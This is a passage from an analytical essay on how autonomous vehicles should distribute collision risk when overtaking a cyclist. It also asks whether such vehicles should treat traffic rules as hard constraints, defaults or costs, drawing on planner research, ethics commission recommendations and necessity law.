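| Expected value | The average over all outcomes | 0.05 |
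| Worst case | The most severe possible outcome | 100 |
| Value at risk at 99.9% | The level that harm stays within 99.9% of the time | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk at 99.9% | The average over the worst 0.1% of outcomes | 50 |

A limit of 10 would permit this manoeuvre under the expected value or the value at risk, but forbid it under the other two measures. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares candidate paths under the same four measures and finds that the best path depends on the measure and on the acceptable level of risk.

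In one of that paper's examples, the chosen measure and threshold cap the probability of a collision at 0.001. If that cap applies to each manoeuvre, a fleet that overtakes ten million times a year, like the one imagined earlier, could have up to 10,000 collisions a year without exceeding it. Designers must therefore specify whether a threshold applies to a manoeuvre, a trip or a year of driving, whose risk it limits, and what the car should do when every available path exceeds it.

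One way to set a limit on acceptable risk is to start from the risk that human drivers cause today. Geisslinger and colleagues treat this only as a first indication, since the public is likely to demand much more of AVs. Another paper from the Technical University of Munich, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning*, proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. The comparison is imperfect because a patient usually bears a drug's risks and receives its benefits, whereas overtaking a cyclist benefits mainly the AV's passenger and puts part of the risk on the cyclist and oncoming traffic.

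### Whose safety comes first

Even a perfectly specified limit would not determine how to divide the risk that remains. Suppose the AV is going to pass the cyclist by one of two paths. Path A stays close to the cyclist and enters the opposite lane only briefly. Path B gives the cyclist more room but brings the AV nearer to an oncoming car. The table gives each person's risk in invented units.

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total | Highest | Average gap between two people |
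|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Path B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 1.3 |

A planner that minimizes the total picks path A. One that protects the worst-off person picks path B, because nobody bears more than 3 units there. A planner that aims for equal shares also picks B, as does one that puts the cyclist first.

These last three principles agree only because of the numbers in this example. If path B exposed the passenger and the oncoming driver to 5 units each, a strict rule of putting the cyclist first would still select B, but a rule that minimised the total risk, the highest risk or the average gap would select A.

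Each principle also has a known weakness. Minimizing total risk can put most of it on one person, as long as the others' combined risk falls by slightly more than that person's rises. Protecting the worst-off person ignores how many others face more risk as a result. Cutting the highest risk from 4 to 3.9 would justify raising everybody else's from 1 to 3.9. Under the equality principle, a path that exposed all three people to 5 units would score better than path B, although it is worse for every one of them. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection.

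A milder kind of priority gives the cyclist's risk extra weight in the total. Even a modest weight can decide the manoeuvre. In this example, the vehicle takes path B if one unit of the cyclist's risk counts for more than 1⅓ units of anybody else's.

Staying well behind the cyclist might expose the three people to 0.5, 0.5 and 0 units of risk, which is better than either path under every principle. The AV can therefore use rules for sharing risk to decide how to pass, but whether it should pass at all depends on how much weight the delay is given and how much risk is acceptable.

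### A planner that distributes risk

The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues developed in 2022 combines a limit on risk with several principles for distributing it. A framework that Geisslinger and four co-authors proposed in 2021 already combined low total risk, priority for the worst-off and equal treatment. The planner added responsibility and a maximum acceptable risk. Its journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023.

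The software generates many possible paths by combining different sideways positions with different speeds. For each path, it calculates a risk for every road user as

R = p · H,

where p is the probability of a collision and H the harm to that person if it happens. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where others will move and how uncertain each prediction is. Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B,

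Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α),

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area)),

where m stands for mass, v for speed and α for the angle between the directions of travel. The coefficients c₀, c₁ and c_area (which depends on the part of the vehicle that is hit) come from US crash data, with the chance of a serious injury as the yardstick. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one model for people inside vehicles and another for people without that protection.

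The first formula shows that mass matters because a collision changes the lighter party's speed more. If a 1,500 kg AV travelling at 40 km/h hits the back of a cyclist riding at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 19 km/h and the car's by about 1 km/h. The harm model leaves out property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

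The risk to each person changes along a path, so the planner uses the highest value. It then sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. From the best level that contains any paths, it picks the path with the lowest cost. It repeats this process after each time step.

The planner's cost function sums risk, comfort and mobility (getting to the destination quickly) to compare valid paths. If no path is valid, the planner drops comfort and mobility and compares risk alone until a valid path appears. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate the maximum acceptable risk with an AV behind cyclists. Overtaking would exceed this limit and staying behind would not, so the AV stays behind however much time it loses. If overtaking were less risky or the limit were higher, the lost time would count again and the AV might overtake.

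The risk part of the cost is

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R,

where each w is a weight. The four terms work as follows.

- J_B is the average risk across all road users, so a low value means a low total. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the Bayes principle.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, which rewards equal shares.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ of at least 1. Because harm lies between 0 and 1, a larger γ makes this term smaller.
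- J_R is a deduction for risks that road users are themselves responsible for.

For the two paths in the example, J_B is 2 for A and 2.3 for B, and J_E is 2 for A and 1.3 for B. With equal weights on these two terms, B is preferred because its total is lower, at 3.7 compared with 4 for A. The third term, J_M, could reverse this. It measures harm rather than risk, so it differs from the rule of lowering the highest risk in the table. If the worst possible outcome of B is a head-on crash, J_M counts against B even if that crash is very unlikely.

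The planner's paths extend only 2 seconds ahead, but overtaking the slow cyclist, as described earlier, takes more than 5. When the AV pulls out, its risk calculation would therefore miss an oncoming car that becomes dangerous in the fourth second. A 2-second plan also cannot include ten minutes of delay behind the cyclist, so the mobility weight has to stand in for that delay.

### Results by type of road user

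Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection of traffic situations for research. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and the researchers also drew on scenes constructed to be dangerous. The scenarios covered urban roads, rural roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. The planners they compared included a "selfish" one that minimized only the AV's own risk and a standard one that did not account for risk. The ethical planner gave all its principles equal weight.

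Most risks were close to zero under all three planners, so the analysis focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users.

| Group | Highest risks under the ethical planner |
|---|---|
| The AV itself | Similar to the selfish planner |
| All other road users | Clearly lower than under the selfish planner |
| Vulnerable road users | Clearly lower than under the selfish planner, but still higher than for other groups |

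Both planners that considered risk lowered it for every group compared with the standard planner. According to Geisslinger and colleagues, the ethical planner shifts risk from vulnerable road users to the AV compared with the selfish one, and it lowers the road users' risk by more than it raises the AV's. Pedestrians and cyclists still face more risk than people in cars because the same collision injures them more.

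The harm from simulated crashes mostly followed this pattern, but the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this mismatch to the small number of crashes and to inaccuracies in the risk model, which accounts only for uncertainty about where other people will move and ignores errors in the car's own perception and control.

The simulated road users also followed fixed tracks and did not react to the AV, so the researchers switched off the responsibility principle, and the experiment provides no evidence about it. The results suggest that an AV can protect people outside the car without adding much risk for its passengers. They cannot show which weights or risk limit are right, and Geisslinger and colleagues leave both to a social consensus among road users.

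### Later work on the planner

Other researchers use the planner as a reference point, and some criticize it. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, report the objection that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose each other. They do so in the choice between Paths A and B, where seeking the lowest total favors one path and seeking equal shares favors the other. Weighting the principles settles such a conflict but does not justify putting one principle ahead of another.

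Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner estimates risk only from the AV's point of view. An AV that cuts in after passing through another driver's blind spot may know that it has enough room, while the other driver does not and may feel in danger. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how severely a collision would hurt each party. This objection is weaker and seems unfair to Geisslinger and colleagues, whose harm model uses the masses of both parties and treats unprotected people separately.

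Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimize the AV's risk as the AV estimates it, the risk as it looks to other road users, or the average of the two. The AV cannot see what other road users see, so it has to estimate how predictable its own movements are to them. The researchers ran 683 scenarios with T-junctions, merging lanes and a US highway.

Compared with the purely self-interested setting, averaging the two perspectives raised the AV's own risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered every other road user's by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The setting that considered only other people's perspectives did worst overall because it put so much risk on the AV. The averaging planner merged into a narrow gap when others could predict the AV well, but otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger one. Other road users did not react to the AV in these simulations either, and the researchers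 set their uncertainty by hand because good models of it do not yet exist.

The cyclist cannot easily see a car coming from behind, so this approach would favour a slow, obvious overtake over a quick one that leaves the same gap.

Geisslinger's co-author Poszler has continued the ethical side of the work. *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (Poszler, 2024) proposes a decision model for hazardous traffic situations and lists value-laden terms that still need a technical specification. TUM (2023), the Munich university, announced plans to move tests of the software from the simulator to the street with its research vehicle EDGAR.

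### What ethics commissions recommend

Two official bodies influenced the Munich design. The German Ethics Commission presented a code for automated driving in 2017, and an expert group of the European Commission made 20 recommendations in 2020.

Geisslinger and colleagues cite the German code in support of "balancing risks". Balancing implies that one person's risk can count against another's, so the phrase fits a planner with weights and a limit better than one that gives a single party strict priority. They also say that ethics committees treat safety as the highest objective and want software to distinguish between protected and unprotected road users.

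By their account, the European group asks that vulnerable road users receive protection similar to everyone else's. This demand for equality differs from the Delft experts' priority for the cyclist. A cyclist has no airbag or metal shell, so the car has to take more care around the cyclist to bring the two levels of protection closer together. Once the levels are equal, the demand gives no reason to go further. Path B goes further, leaving the cyclist with 1 unit and the others with 3. A path with 2 units for each person would match the demand better and have the same total as path A.

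It is less clear whether the European advice covers ordinary driving. Suryana and colleagues read it as guidance for crashes the car can no longer avoid. Geisslinger and colleagues stress that the European group regards such dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management, to which "shared ethical principles" should apply. On their reading, the principles for a crash also apply to much smaller risks, such as those of passing a cyclist.

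### The competent and careful driver

The "competent and careful" driver in the UN guidelines is a benchmark for ethically straightforward situations. According to Suryana and colleagues, assessors can compare an AV with a model of this driver on how much time the AV leaves to the vehicle in front, how soon the two vehicles would collide at their current speeds, and where the AV positions itself. An AV that outperforms the model counts as safer than a competent and careful human.

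This tests skill, which is enough when another car cuts in. But behind the cyclist, the AV could pass the test either by keeping a generous distance or by overtaking with a wide gap on a clear road. The benchmark doesn't compare the passenger's ten-minute delay with the extra risk to an oncoming driver.

Before regulators could extend the model by recording what careful drivers do behind slow cyclists, they would have to decide whether careful drivers wait or cross the line, which is what they hoped to learn from the model.

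### Is priority for vulnerable people fair?

A passenger might object because their risk is three times as high on path B as on path A, even though they have done nothing wrong and may be a child. They might ask why anyone should bear more risk for having chosen a car, or for having no other way to travel.

Protecting others usually takes little from the passenger's safety. In both sets of simulations, the AV's risk rose slightly or barely noticeably, while the risk to others fell by more. The passenger also benefits from the overtake and sits in the vehicle that makes it dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that motorized road users have a special responsibility because their mass and speed create most of the danger, and that there would be hardly any traffic deaths without motor vehicles. Their planner therefore assigns every motorized road user a small amount of responsibility,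 however well they drive.

These arguments support extra care for cyclists, but not an unlimited sacrifice of passengers. Tolksdorf and colleagues got poor results in the setting that considered only other people's perspectives, which is a reason to avoid going that far. One of the Delft experts told Suryana and colleagues that an AV should protect its occupants first in uncertain situations, yet ranked the cyclist above the passenger in the overtaking scenario. The two views are consistent because the passenger in that scenario risked only being late, and putting a cyclist's safety before a passenger's time doesn't require putting it before the passenger's life.

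The oncoming driver has a stronger objection to path B than the passenger does. This driver's risk also triples, but the driver gains nothing from the overtake and did not choose to ride in the AV. A rule that compares only cyclists with passengers leaves out the oncoming driver. The same limit on risk should protect everyone, so the AV should wait if path B exceeds that limit for the oncoming driver.

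Another objection is that priority for vulnerable people rewards carelessness, such as stepping out in front of an AV because it always stops. Geisslinger and colleagues respond with their responsibility term,

J_R = Σ rᵢ · Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is a person's risk and rᵢ, which is at least 0 and always less than 1, is that person's share of responsibility for it. The planner works out where each road user could physically and lawfully be over the next moments. If a possible collision lies outside that area because somebody would have to break a rule to get there, that person's risk receives a discount. With an rᵢ of 0.5, half of it drops out of the total. The terms for equality and greatest harm still count the person in full, and since rᵢ never reaches 1, nobody's risk disappears from the total. (For this to work as intended, J_R has to be an average like J_B, although the paper prints it as a sum.)

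The discount seems reasonable when the alternative is to put the risk on someone who has followed the rules. It is less convincing as a deterrent. Pedestrians will not know the value of rᵢ, and anyone who is not deterred by the danger of being run over is unlikely to be deterred by a slightly greater danger. A higher chance of death is also a much harsher penalty than a fine for jaywalking.

The car may also misjudge the person. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the street carelessly and one fleeing an attacker, but the software usually cannot detect it. A young child who runs after a ball breaks the same rule as an adult showing off. Until a car can tell such people apart, a small discount is safer than a large one.

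The cyclist in the scenario is riding slowly but lawfully. Riding slowly delays other people, but it does not make the cyclist responsible for the risk created by overtaking, so there is no reason for the planner to give the cyclist's safety less weight.

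## Traffic rules as defaults

A limit on risk restricts how an AV may pass a cyclist, but it doesn't determine whether the AV may cross a double yellow line to do so. The line forbids crossing even when the risk is low, so designers also have to decide how binding traffic rules are.

### Constraint, default or cost

A default rule is weaker than a hard constraint, which no gain can override, but stronger than a penalty, which any large enough gain can outweigh. Only certain kinds of reasons justify departing from it. If the passenger's lost time isn't one of them, the vehicle should follow the rule no matter how much time the passenger loses.

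The table applies all three treatments to the ban on crossing the line. The toy planner adds 1 penalty point for each second of delay, 500 for crossing, and now 100,000 for injuring somebody. The default version accepts two justifications for crossing: it prevents an injury, or something blocks the lane. The opposite lane is clear in every row.

| Situation | Hard constraint | Default | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
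| Following the cyclist delays the passenger by 2 minutes | Follows | Follows | Follows |
| Following delays the passenger by 20 minutes | Follows | Follows | Crosses |
| A fallen tree blocks the lane | Waits for somebody to remove it | Crosses | Crosses if the wait would exceed 500 seconds |
| The cyclist falls and the AV cannot stop in time | Brakes and hits the cyclist | Crosses | Crosses |

On most trips, an AV that treats a traffic rule as a default behaves the same as one that treats it as a constraint. An AV that treats the rule as a penalty to be weighed against other factors behaves differently more often, because delays are common and a long enough delay outweighs the penalty for crossing the center line. An engineer could prevent this by raising the penalty to a million points, but then the AV would hit a fallen cyclist rather than cross the line. No single penalty can make the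 planner ignore delay and still respond to the risk of injury.

### Exceptions already in the law

A driver who uses an exception in the law does not depart from the rules, even if the manoeuvre looks like a violation to a bystander.

Rule 129 of the UK Highway Code forbids drivers to cross double white lines when the nearer line is solid, but allows them to cross if necessary to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less, provided the road is clear. The cyclist in the earlier example rides at 20 km/h (about 12 mph), so a British driver could not use this exception unless the cyclist slowed to 16 km/h.

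British law also permits crossing where it is safe and necessary to avoid an accident, or because of circumstances outside the driver's control. A hard constraint that included these exceptions would let the AV steer round the fallen cyclist and probably round the tree as well. Strict compliance looks foolish in the table partly because the toy planner omits them. They are harder to encode than the rest of the rule because an engineer has to turn "necessary" into something a computer can check.

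In the United States, the law varies by state. Colorado drivers may cross a double yellow line to pass a cyclist if it is safe and they leave at least three feet, according to Boulder County. North Carolina often allows it too. According to NCDOT, the state's transport department, the driver must leave four feet or move entirely into the left lane, and the cyclist must not be turning left or signalling a left turn. Pennsylvania added an exception for cycles to its no-passing statute in 2012, according to Justia's *2020 Pennsylvania Consolidated & Unconsolidated Statutes* (2020).

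According to CyclingSavvy's *The Double Yellow Line*, most states without a specific exception have a general one that allows driving left of the centre when an obstruction makes it necessary. Whether a moving cyclist counts as an obstruction is debatable. CyclingSavvy, which supports cyclists, dislikes the word but considers it adequate until legislators write something more specific.

The same overtake, at 20 km/h with a wide gap and a clear road, is lawful in Colorado, a violation in Britain and legally uncertain in many other places. A manufacturer that promises strict compliance has to load different rules for different places and choose an interpretation where the law is unclear.

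### The case for strict compliance

The argument that an AV should treat every rule, together with its exceptions, as a hard constraint has five premises.

1. People can share the road safely with AVs only if they can predict them, and traffic rules are the best guide to what a vehicle will do.
2. Legislators and road authorities have the right to decide how much risk drivers may impose on others, and car manufacturers do not.
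3. In a fleet, every departure is a policy.
4. An AV cannot reliably judge when a departure is justified.
5. If a rule works badly, the public can change it.

Some of the Delft experts support the appeal to predictability. One told Suryana and colleagues that rules remain a stable reference when moral guidance is unclear, and the expert with the legal background said that following the law reduces ambiguity. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that if people expect AVs always to stop at red lights and one drives on, it may count in law as driving without reasonable consideration for others. But people predict what vehicles will do from what they usually see. Where most drivers pull out round a slow cyclist, a car that stays behind for ten minutes may surprise the driver following it.

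The law's democratic authority is a stronger reason not to let a company overrule it. A speed limit sets how much danger a town accepts in exchange for quicker journeys, and a manufacturer that lets its cars exceed the limit by 10 km/h changes that decision without consulting anyone. Democratic authority is a weaker argument for rigid rules, because legislators themselves leave room for discretion. British law requires "due care" and "reasonable consideration", which no list of hard constraints captures. For example, a driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog can still be guilty of careless driving.

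The scale of a fleet is also a reason to decide openly and in advance whether its cars may break a traffic rule, but it does not settle the answer. Some respondents to a British consultation feared that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the real limit. With a fleet this is almost certain, since every car would have the same tolerance. But a fleet also multiplies the effects of obeying a bad rule.

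Reed and colleagues are pessimistic about the vehicle's judgement. They argue that a car that learns from recorded driving will have few crashes to learn from, because crashes are rare. It will not learn why a manoeuvre was right, so it cannot apply the reason to a new situation, and it cannot justify its choice afterwards in court. The last two objections describe the software of 2021 and may be out of date. The first still holds, because it depends on traffic rather than software.

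How much this matters depends on what the car has to judge. An AV can measure a cyclist's speed better than a person can and is not distracted by phones, but it is much less reliable at recognizing an emergency. Strict compliance also requires some judgement of both kinds, as the British exceptions show.

The remaining option is to change the rule, which works well in the cyclist case. The situation is common, legislators can describe it in a sentence, and several legislatures have done so. Changing the road can work too. In the British consultation, the car industry's trade body, SMMT, suggested redesigning streets so that AVs would not need to mount the pavement. But a new law takes years, and any wording sets a cutoff somewhere, such as between 16 and 17 km/h. Changing the rule also doesn't help in a situation nobody foresaw.

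### The case for defaults

Supporters of treating traffic rules as defaults reply that the rules are written for typical cases, that traffic among human drivers depends on deviations everybody tolerates, and that following the rules rigidly can create danger.

The double yellow line is a rule for typical cases. According to I Am Traffic, a cycling advocacy group, engineers began marking no-passing zones where drivers could not see far enough ahead to pass a vehicle travelling just below the speed limit. Suppose the limit is 40 km/h and the car in front drives at 35. The AV would need about 22 seconds and 480 metres of clear road to gain the 30 metres needed in the earlier example, compared with 120 metres of clear road for passing the cyclist. On a straight road where drivers can see 300 metres ahead, the ban makes sense for passing the car but much less sense for passing the cyclist.

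The same arithmetic partly supports the British exception, since an AV needs only about 100 metres to pass a cyclist travelling at 16 km/h (10 mph). But the distance needed increases gradually with the cyclist's speed, with no jump at 10 mph.

The weakness of the argument is that an AV can detect the line but not the reason for it. The engineer may have painted it because of a hidden driveway or a history of crashes. A car programmed to assume that visibility is the only problem might cross where the line matters most. Road authorities could make it safer to treat the line as a default by including their reasons in digital maps.

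BikeWalk NC, an advocacy group in North Carolina, observes that drivers routinely cross solid lines to pass cyclists and that police routinely ignore this as long as it doesn't endanger oncoming traffic. The group apparently wrote this before the state had its own exception for such passing, and it wanted a clear law because officers struggled to find legal support for ignoring the violation. Reed and colleagues write more generally that police and prosecutors overlook many small breaches or settle them with a warning, and that nobody notices most of the others.

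This arrangement works badly for AVs because they constantly record their own speed and position. Every breach leaves evidence, and the authorities would have to decide whether to prosecute thousands of harmless ones. A police officer who trusts a driver's judgement on an empty road might also be less lenient with a company that has planned the same breach for all its cars.

### Mixed traffic

Tolerance also matters because AVs share the road with people. AVs tend to follow the rules closely and brake gently, while human drivers bend rules and drive just well enough to get where they are going. Neither can easily predict the other. Some engineers have concluded that AVs should break rules where people commonly do, because they won't fit into human traffic otherwise.

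This makes human habit the standard, and some human habits are bad. Speeding is common, but it makes crashes more likely and more severe, so an AV should not speed just to blend in. Crossing a line to give a cyclist more room may be justified, but an AV would need a better reason to do it than that it is common.

Keeping a person involved in manoeuvres that software handles badly can also make AVs and people more compatible, provided the task isn't too hard for an ordinary driver. Another way is to make human driving more like automated driving, for instance by fitting conventional cars with speed limiters. Drivers have no legal or moral right to endanger others by speeding, so limiters would not take away any freedom they are entitled to, though some drivers would call them an attack on their freedom.

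Speed limiters would reduce the pressure on AVs to speed, but they would not help the AV behind the cyclist, because the human driver behind it is already moving slowly and wants to get past. A person on board or in a control centre could help there. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) notes that researchers have found drawbacks in every strategy proposed for coordinating AVs with other road users, including drawbacks for safety, democracy and accountability.

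### Does strict compliance endanger other people?

The case for treating traffic rules as defaults depends largely on the claim that obeying them can be dangerous. As evidence, Reed and colleagues cite a figure from a 2021 study by Goodall, who found that AVs were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven vehicles to be struck from behind. He suggested that AVs' behavior at intersections, particularly where and when they stopped or remained stopped, was a likely contributor. Early crash reports are consistent with this finding. Just under 20 crashes involved AVs in 2015, and in most of them a conventional car ran into the back of a slow-moving AV, causing little damage.

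This shows that other drivers misjudged AVs, but not that traffic law was the cause. An AV that stops fully at a stop sign, where most people roll through, is obeying a rule. One that hesitates at an intersection after its turn has come is driving more cautiously than any rule requires. Both can lead to the same rear-end collision, but only the first supports the case for breaking rules, because the second calls for better driving within the law.

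A high rate of rear-end collisions is also compatible with a good overall safety record, because an AV that stops more often may be hit from behind more often but run over fewer pedestrians. A figure from 2021 is weak evidence about the AVs of 2026, whose software has had five more years of development.

Hard braking is far more common than crashes and often precedes them, but it has the same problem as a measure. Some respondents to the British consultation wanted AVs to be allowed to exceed a lower speed limit briefly so that they would not brake sharply at the sign. But an AV with a map of speed limits can obey the law by slowing gently before it reaches the sign. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to record which rule applied at each crash or hard-braking event, whether the AV was obeying it, and whether most drivers at that spot do. They would also need to compare the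 result with similar places where drivers generally comply.

If the AV stays 15 metres behind the cyclist, an impatient driver behind it may decide to pass both. That driver has to gain about 20 metres more than the AV would have, which at the same speeds takes 9 seconds in total and needs 200 metres of clear road, compared with 120 for the AV. By refusing to cross the line, the AV may therefore leave the crossing to a driver who needs more room and has a poorer view. The size of this danger depends on how often drivers attempt this pass behind AVs, which would have to be measured. The AV can also prevent it lawfully by pulling over where there is space and letting the queue go by.

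The claim is plausible in particular situations but has not been proven in general so far. This is enough to reject the view that obeying a rule is always safest, but it is far from showing that AVs would be safer overall if they broke more rules.

### The European recommendation

In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), the European Commission's expert group takes a position between the two camps. The group holds that traffic rules are only a means to road safety, so greater safety may sometimes require breaking one. Its fourth recommendation offers three ways to deal with such cases.

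Policymakers can change the rule so that the AV no longer has to break it, as Pennsylvania did for cyclists. The AV can also hand control to a human, in the car or in a remote centre, who decides whether to break the rule. That person must have enough time and information to decide responsibly. Time is a serious limit in emergencies. In a simulator study that Bonnefon and colleagues cite, nobody kept the car on the road when they had two seconds to react to a failure just before a curve. An AV behind a cyclist has plenty of time, but a remote operator may see no further round the bend than the car's cameras.

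The last option is to let the AV break the rule by itself, provided it can explain why, and let the courts decide whether the pursuit of safety justified the breach. The group is cautious about this and wants researchers to study whether a machine can reasonably be expected to weigh one norm against another.

Bonnefon and colleagues also state that comfort and efficiency do not justify breaking a rule. This excludes the passenger's lateness as a reason to overtake, and apparently the delay to the drivers in the queue too. It is less clear whether the cyclist's unease counts, because the recommendations focus on physical harm. Overtaking in the scenario would be justified only if it could be shown to make somebody safer.

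Courts can decide whether breaking a traffic rule was justified only if the law lets them consider the reasons. Speeding can be a strict liability offence, which means the prosecution has to prove the car's speed but not the driver's intentions. A planner may treat the speed limit as a default, but a good explanation for exceeding it would not undo such an offence. National AV statutes determine who would be liable.

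### Speed limits, kerbs and a formula for good driving

Reed and colleagues examined whether people agree on when an AV may break a rule. They drew on published responses to a consultation that the Law Commission of England and Wales opened in 2018, and they informally questioned experts in their own network. The consultation received replies from 178 organizations and individuals. Neither group is a sample of the public, so the results are better evidence of which arguments exist than of how many people accept them.

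Some respondents thought nothing could justify speeding. They argued that an AV should not start a manoeuvre that requires it, or should abandon the manoeuvre if already under way. Others would allow an AV to exceed the limit to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived. One suggestion was to cap the time above the limit at 5 or 10 seconds. Nobody wanted AVs to travel much faster than the limit, and respondents did not support speeding just because an occupant asked.

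Support for letting an autonomous vehicle mount the pavement fell as the purpose moved away from safety. A majority would accept it as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority would accept it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through, and about a third would accept it to keep traffic moving. A minority wanted to forbid it in all cases because of the danger to people who might not be able to get out of the way.

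The law also treats these purposes differently. In Britain, driving on the pavement is not an offence if the driver does it to save a life or meet a similar emergency, so an AV that mounts the kerb to avoid hitting a child may not be breaking the law. It is less clear whether this exception covers making room for an ambulance, since the Highway Code advises drivers not to mount the kerb for one. Mounting the kerb to let another car pass in a narrow street would clearly break the rule.

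Reed and colleagues conclude from this disagreement that nobody can write down every permitted exception in advance. They instead propose an "ethical goal function", a mathematical statement of good and bad behaviour that the AV would use to score its options. Legislators would set the function after public consultation, each country could have its own, and governments would revise it as they saw how the cars behaved. Manufacturers could still choose a sporty or comfortable driving style within its limits. Occupants could not alter the function, because a passenger who chose to protect only themselves might cause a pedestrian's death.

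This proposal meets the demand for democratic authority better than a manufacturer's own default. However, Reed and colleagues do not supply such a function, and setting its weights would involve the hardest choices. An AV that picks the speed with the highest score also comes close to treating the speed limit as one factor to weigh against others, although they want explicit rules to remain important. Three of the five authors had sat on the European expert group, so their support for its recommendation is not independent confirmation.

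If an AV may use its own assessment of risk only in exceptional situations, somebody has to define those situations. A default can define them by the reasons that justify departing from a traffic rule, rather than by a list, which would omit the situations that nobody expected and that matter most. For example, "Depart only to prevent an injury" covers a falling cyclist, a landslide and a runaway horse without naming any of them. The planner still has to estimate the risks of obeying and departing, and it may get them wrong, so it should depart only when departing appears much less risky.

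A default of this kind would not allow the overtaking that most of the Delft experts wanted. In the earlier example, staying well back was safer than either way of overtaking. If only safety can justify departing from a rule, the AV will stay behind the cyclist almost as reliably as it would under a hard constraint, and the passenger's best chance of getting past is an exception written into the law.

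## When a departure from a rule is justified

If a traffic rule is a default, someone must decide which reasons justify overriding it. The guidelines from the Delft interviews allow reasons besides preventing injury.

### The three Delft guidelines

Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the cyclist scenario.

- An AV must always put the safety of the most vulnerable road users ahead of the interests of better-protected people, such as its own passengers.
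- An AV should obey the law by default. It may depart from a rule if strict compliance would endanger vulnerable users or harm collective interests, such as sparing road users and the wider public discomfort, confusion or indirect risks. The departure must stay within narrow limits, and the AV may make it only "provided that safety can be fully maintained".
- Any departure should serve the greater public good and not just the convenience of the AV's occupants.

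These guidelines probably allow the AV to cross the double yellow line, because the cyclist dislikes being followed by a car and the drivers in the queue are getting frustrated. The passenger's meeting does not strengthen the justification for crossing.

The weakest part is the phrase "fully maintained", which has no measure. Crossing the line to overtake nearly always exposes someone to a risk that staying behind would not, even if only a driver who comes round the bend unexpectedly fast. Read literally, the phrase would therefore almost never let an AV depart from a rule, while a loose reading would allow any manoeuvre that the manufacturer considers safe enough. Whether safety is fully maintained also depends on what the manoeuvre is compared with. Overtaking usually adds risk compared with staying well back, but a careful AV may well overtake more safely than most human drivers on the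 same road.

Some experts gave more concrete conditions, such as an empty opposite lane or an adequate distance from the cyclist. An engineer can turn both into numbers, such as 120 metres of clear road, but the guideline doesn't require this.

The phrase also fits badly with the best reason for departing from a rule, which is to accept a smaller danger in order to avoid a larger one. If the AV swerves across the line because the cyclist has fallen, it does not fully maintain everybody's safety.

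Discomfort is a doubtful reason to break a rule because almost every traffic rule makes somebody uncomfortable. A red light at an empty junction frustrates the whole queue. A manufacturer could argue that its cars' sensors cover 200 metres in every direction, so driving through the light would be safe and would benefit the queue. The European expert group avoided this problem by ruling out comfort and efficiency as reasons. The cyclist's discomfort deserves more weight than the queue's, but the AV can relieve most of it by dropping back.

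Designers can also satisfy the public-good guideline too easily, because the same overtake can serve both the passenger and the public. If even one car is waiting behind the AV, the manufacturer can say that the AV is crossing the line for the public. A stricter test is whether the departure would still be worth making if the AV had no occupants.

### Necessity in English and German law

Courts have long decided when a person may break a rule to prevent something worse. Lawyers call this defence necessity. The table compares two formulations. The English one comes from the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, and Lord Justice Brooke relied on it in 2000 in a case about separating conjoined twins. The German one is section 34 of the Criminal Code, and section 16 of the Act on Regulatory Offences applies the same test to lesser offences, including most traffic violations.

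| | English formulation | German formulation |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | An inevitable and irreparable evil | A present danger to life, limb, liberty, honour, property or another legal interest |
| Alternatives | The act is needed to avoid the evil | Nothing else would avert the danger |
| Extent of the act | No more than is reasonably necessary | An appropriate means of averting the danger |
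| Balance of harms | The harm done is not disproportionate to the harm avoided | The protected interest substantially outweighs the one harmed |

The German formulation covers more interests, including property, but it requires the harm avoided to clearly exceed the harm done. This requirement would suit AVs, because their estimates of risk are uncertain. Neither formulation would justify breaking a rule for the late passenger, because a missed meeting is not an irreparable evil or a danger in the ordinary sense.

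English judges have also been reluctant to recognize necessity as a general defence. The Scottish Law Commission, which ran the 2018 consultation jointly with its counterpart for England and Wales, attributes this to a worry that defendants would claim they had reasonably chosen the lesser of two evils. English law instead relies on written exceptions, prosecutors' discretion, and the power of police officers to direct drivers to disobey traffic regulations when this is reasonably necessary to protect life or property.

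The consultation paper illustrates this with a child who runs out too suddenly for a car to stop. A driver who swerves onto an apparently empty pavement breaks an 1835 act, but no prosecutor would bring a case, and a driver who failed to swerve might even be guilty of careless or dangerous driving. Some developers nevertheless argued that an AV should only brake, because a car that has followed every road rule would incur no liability. One stakeholder compared the AV to a tram, which nobody expects to leave the rails to avoid a person on the track. The comparison is poor because a tram, unlike a car, cannot steer.

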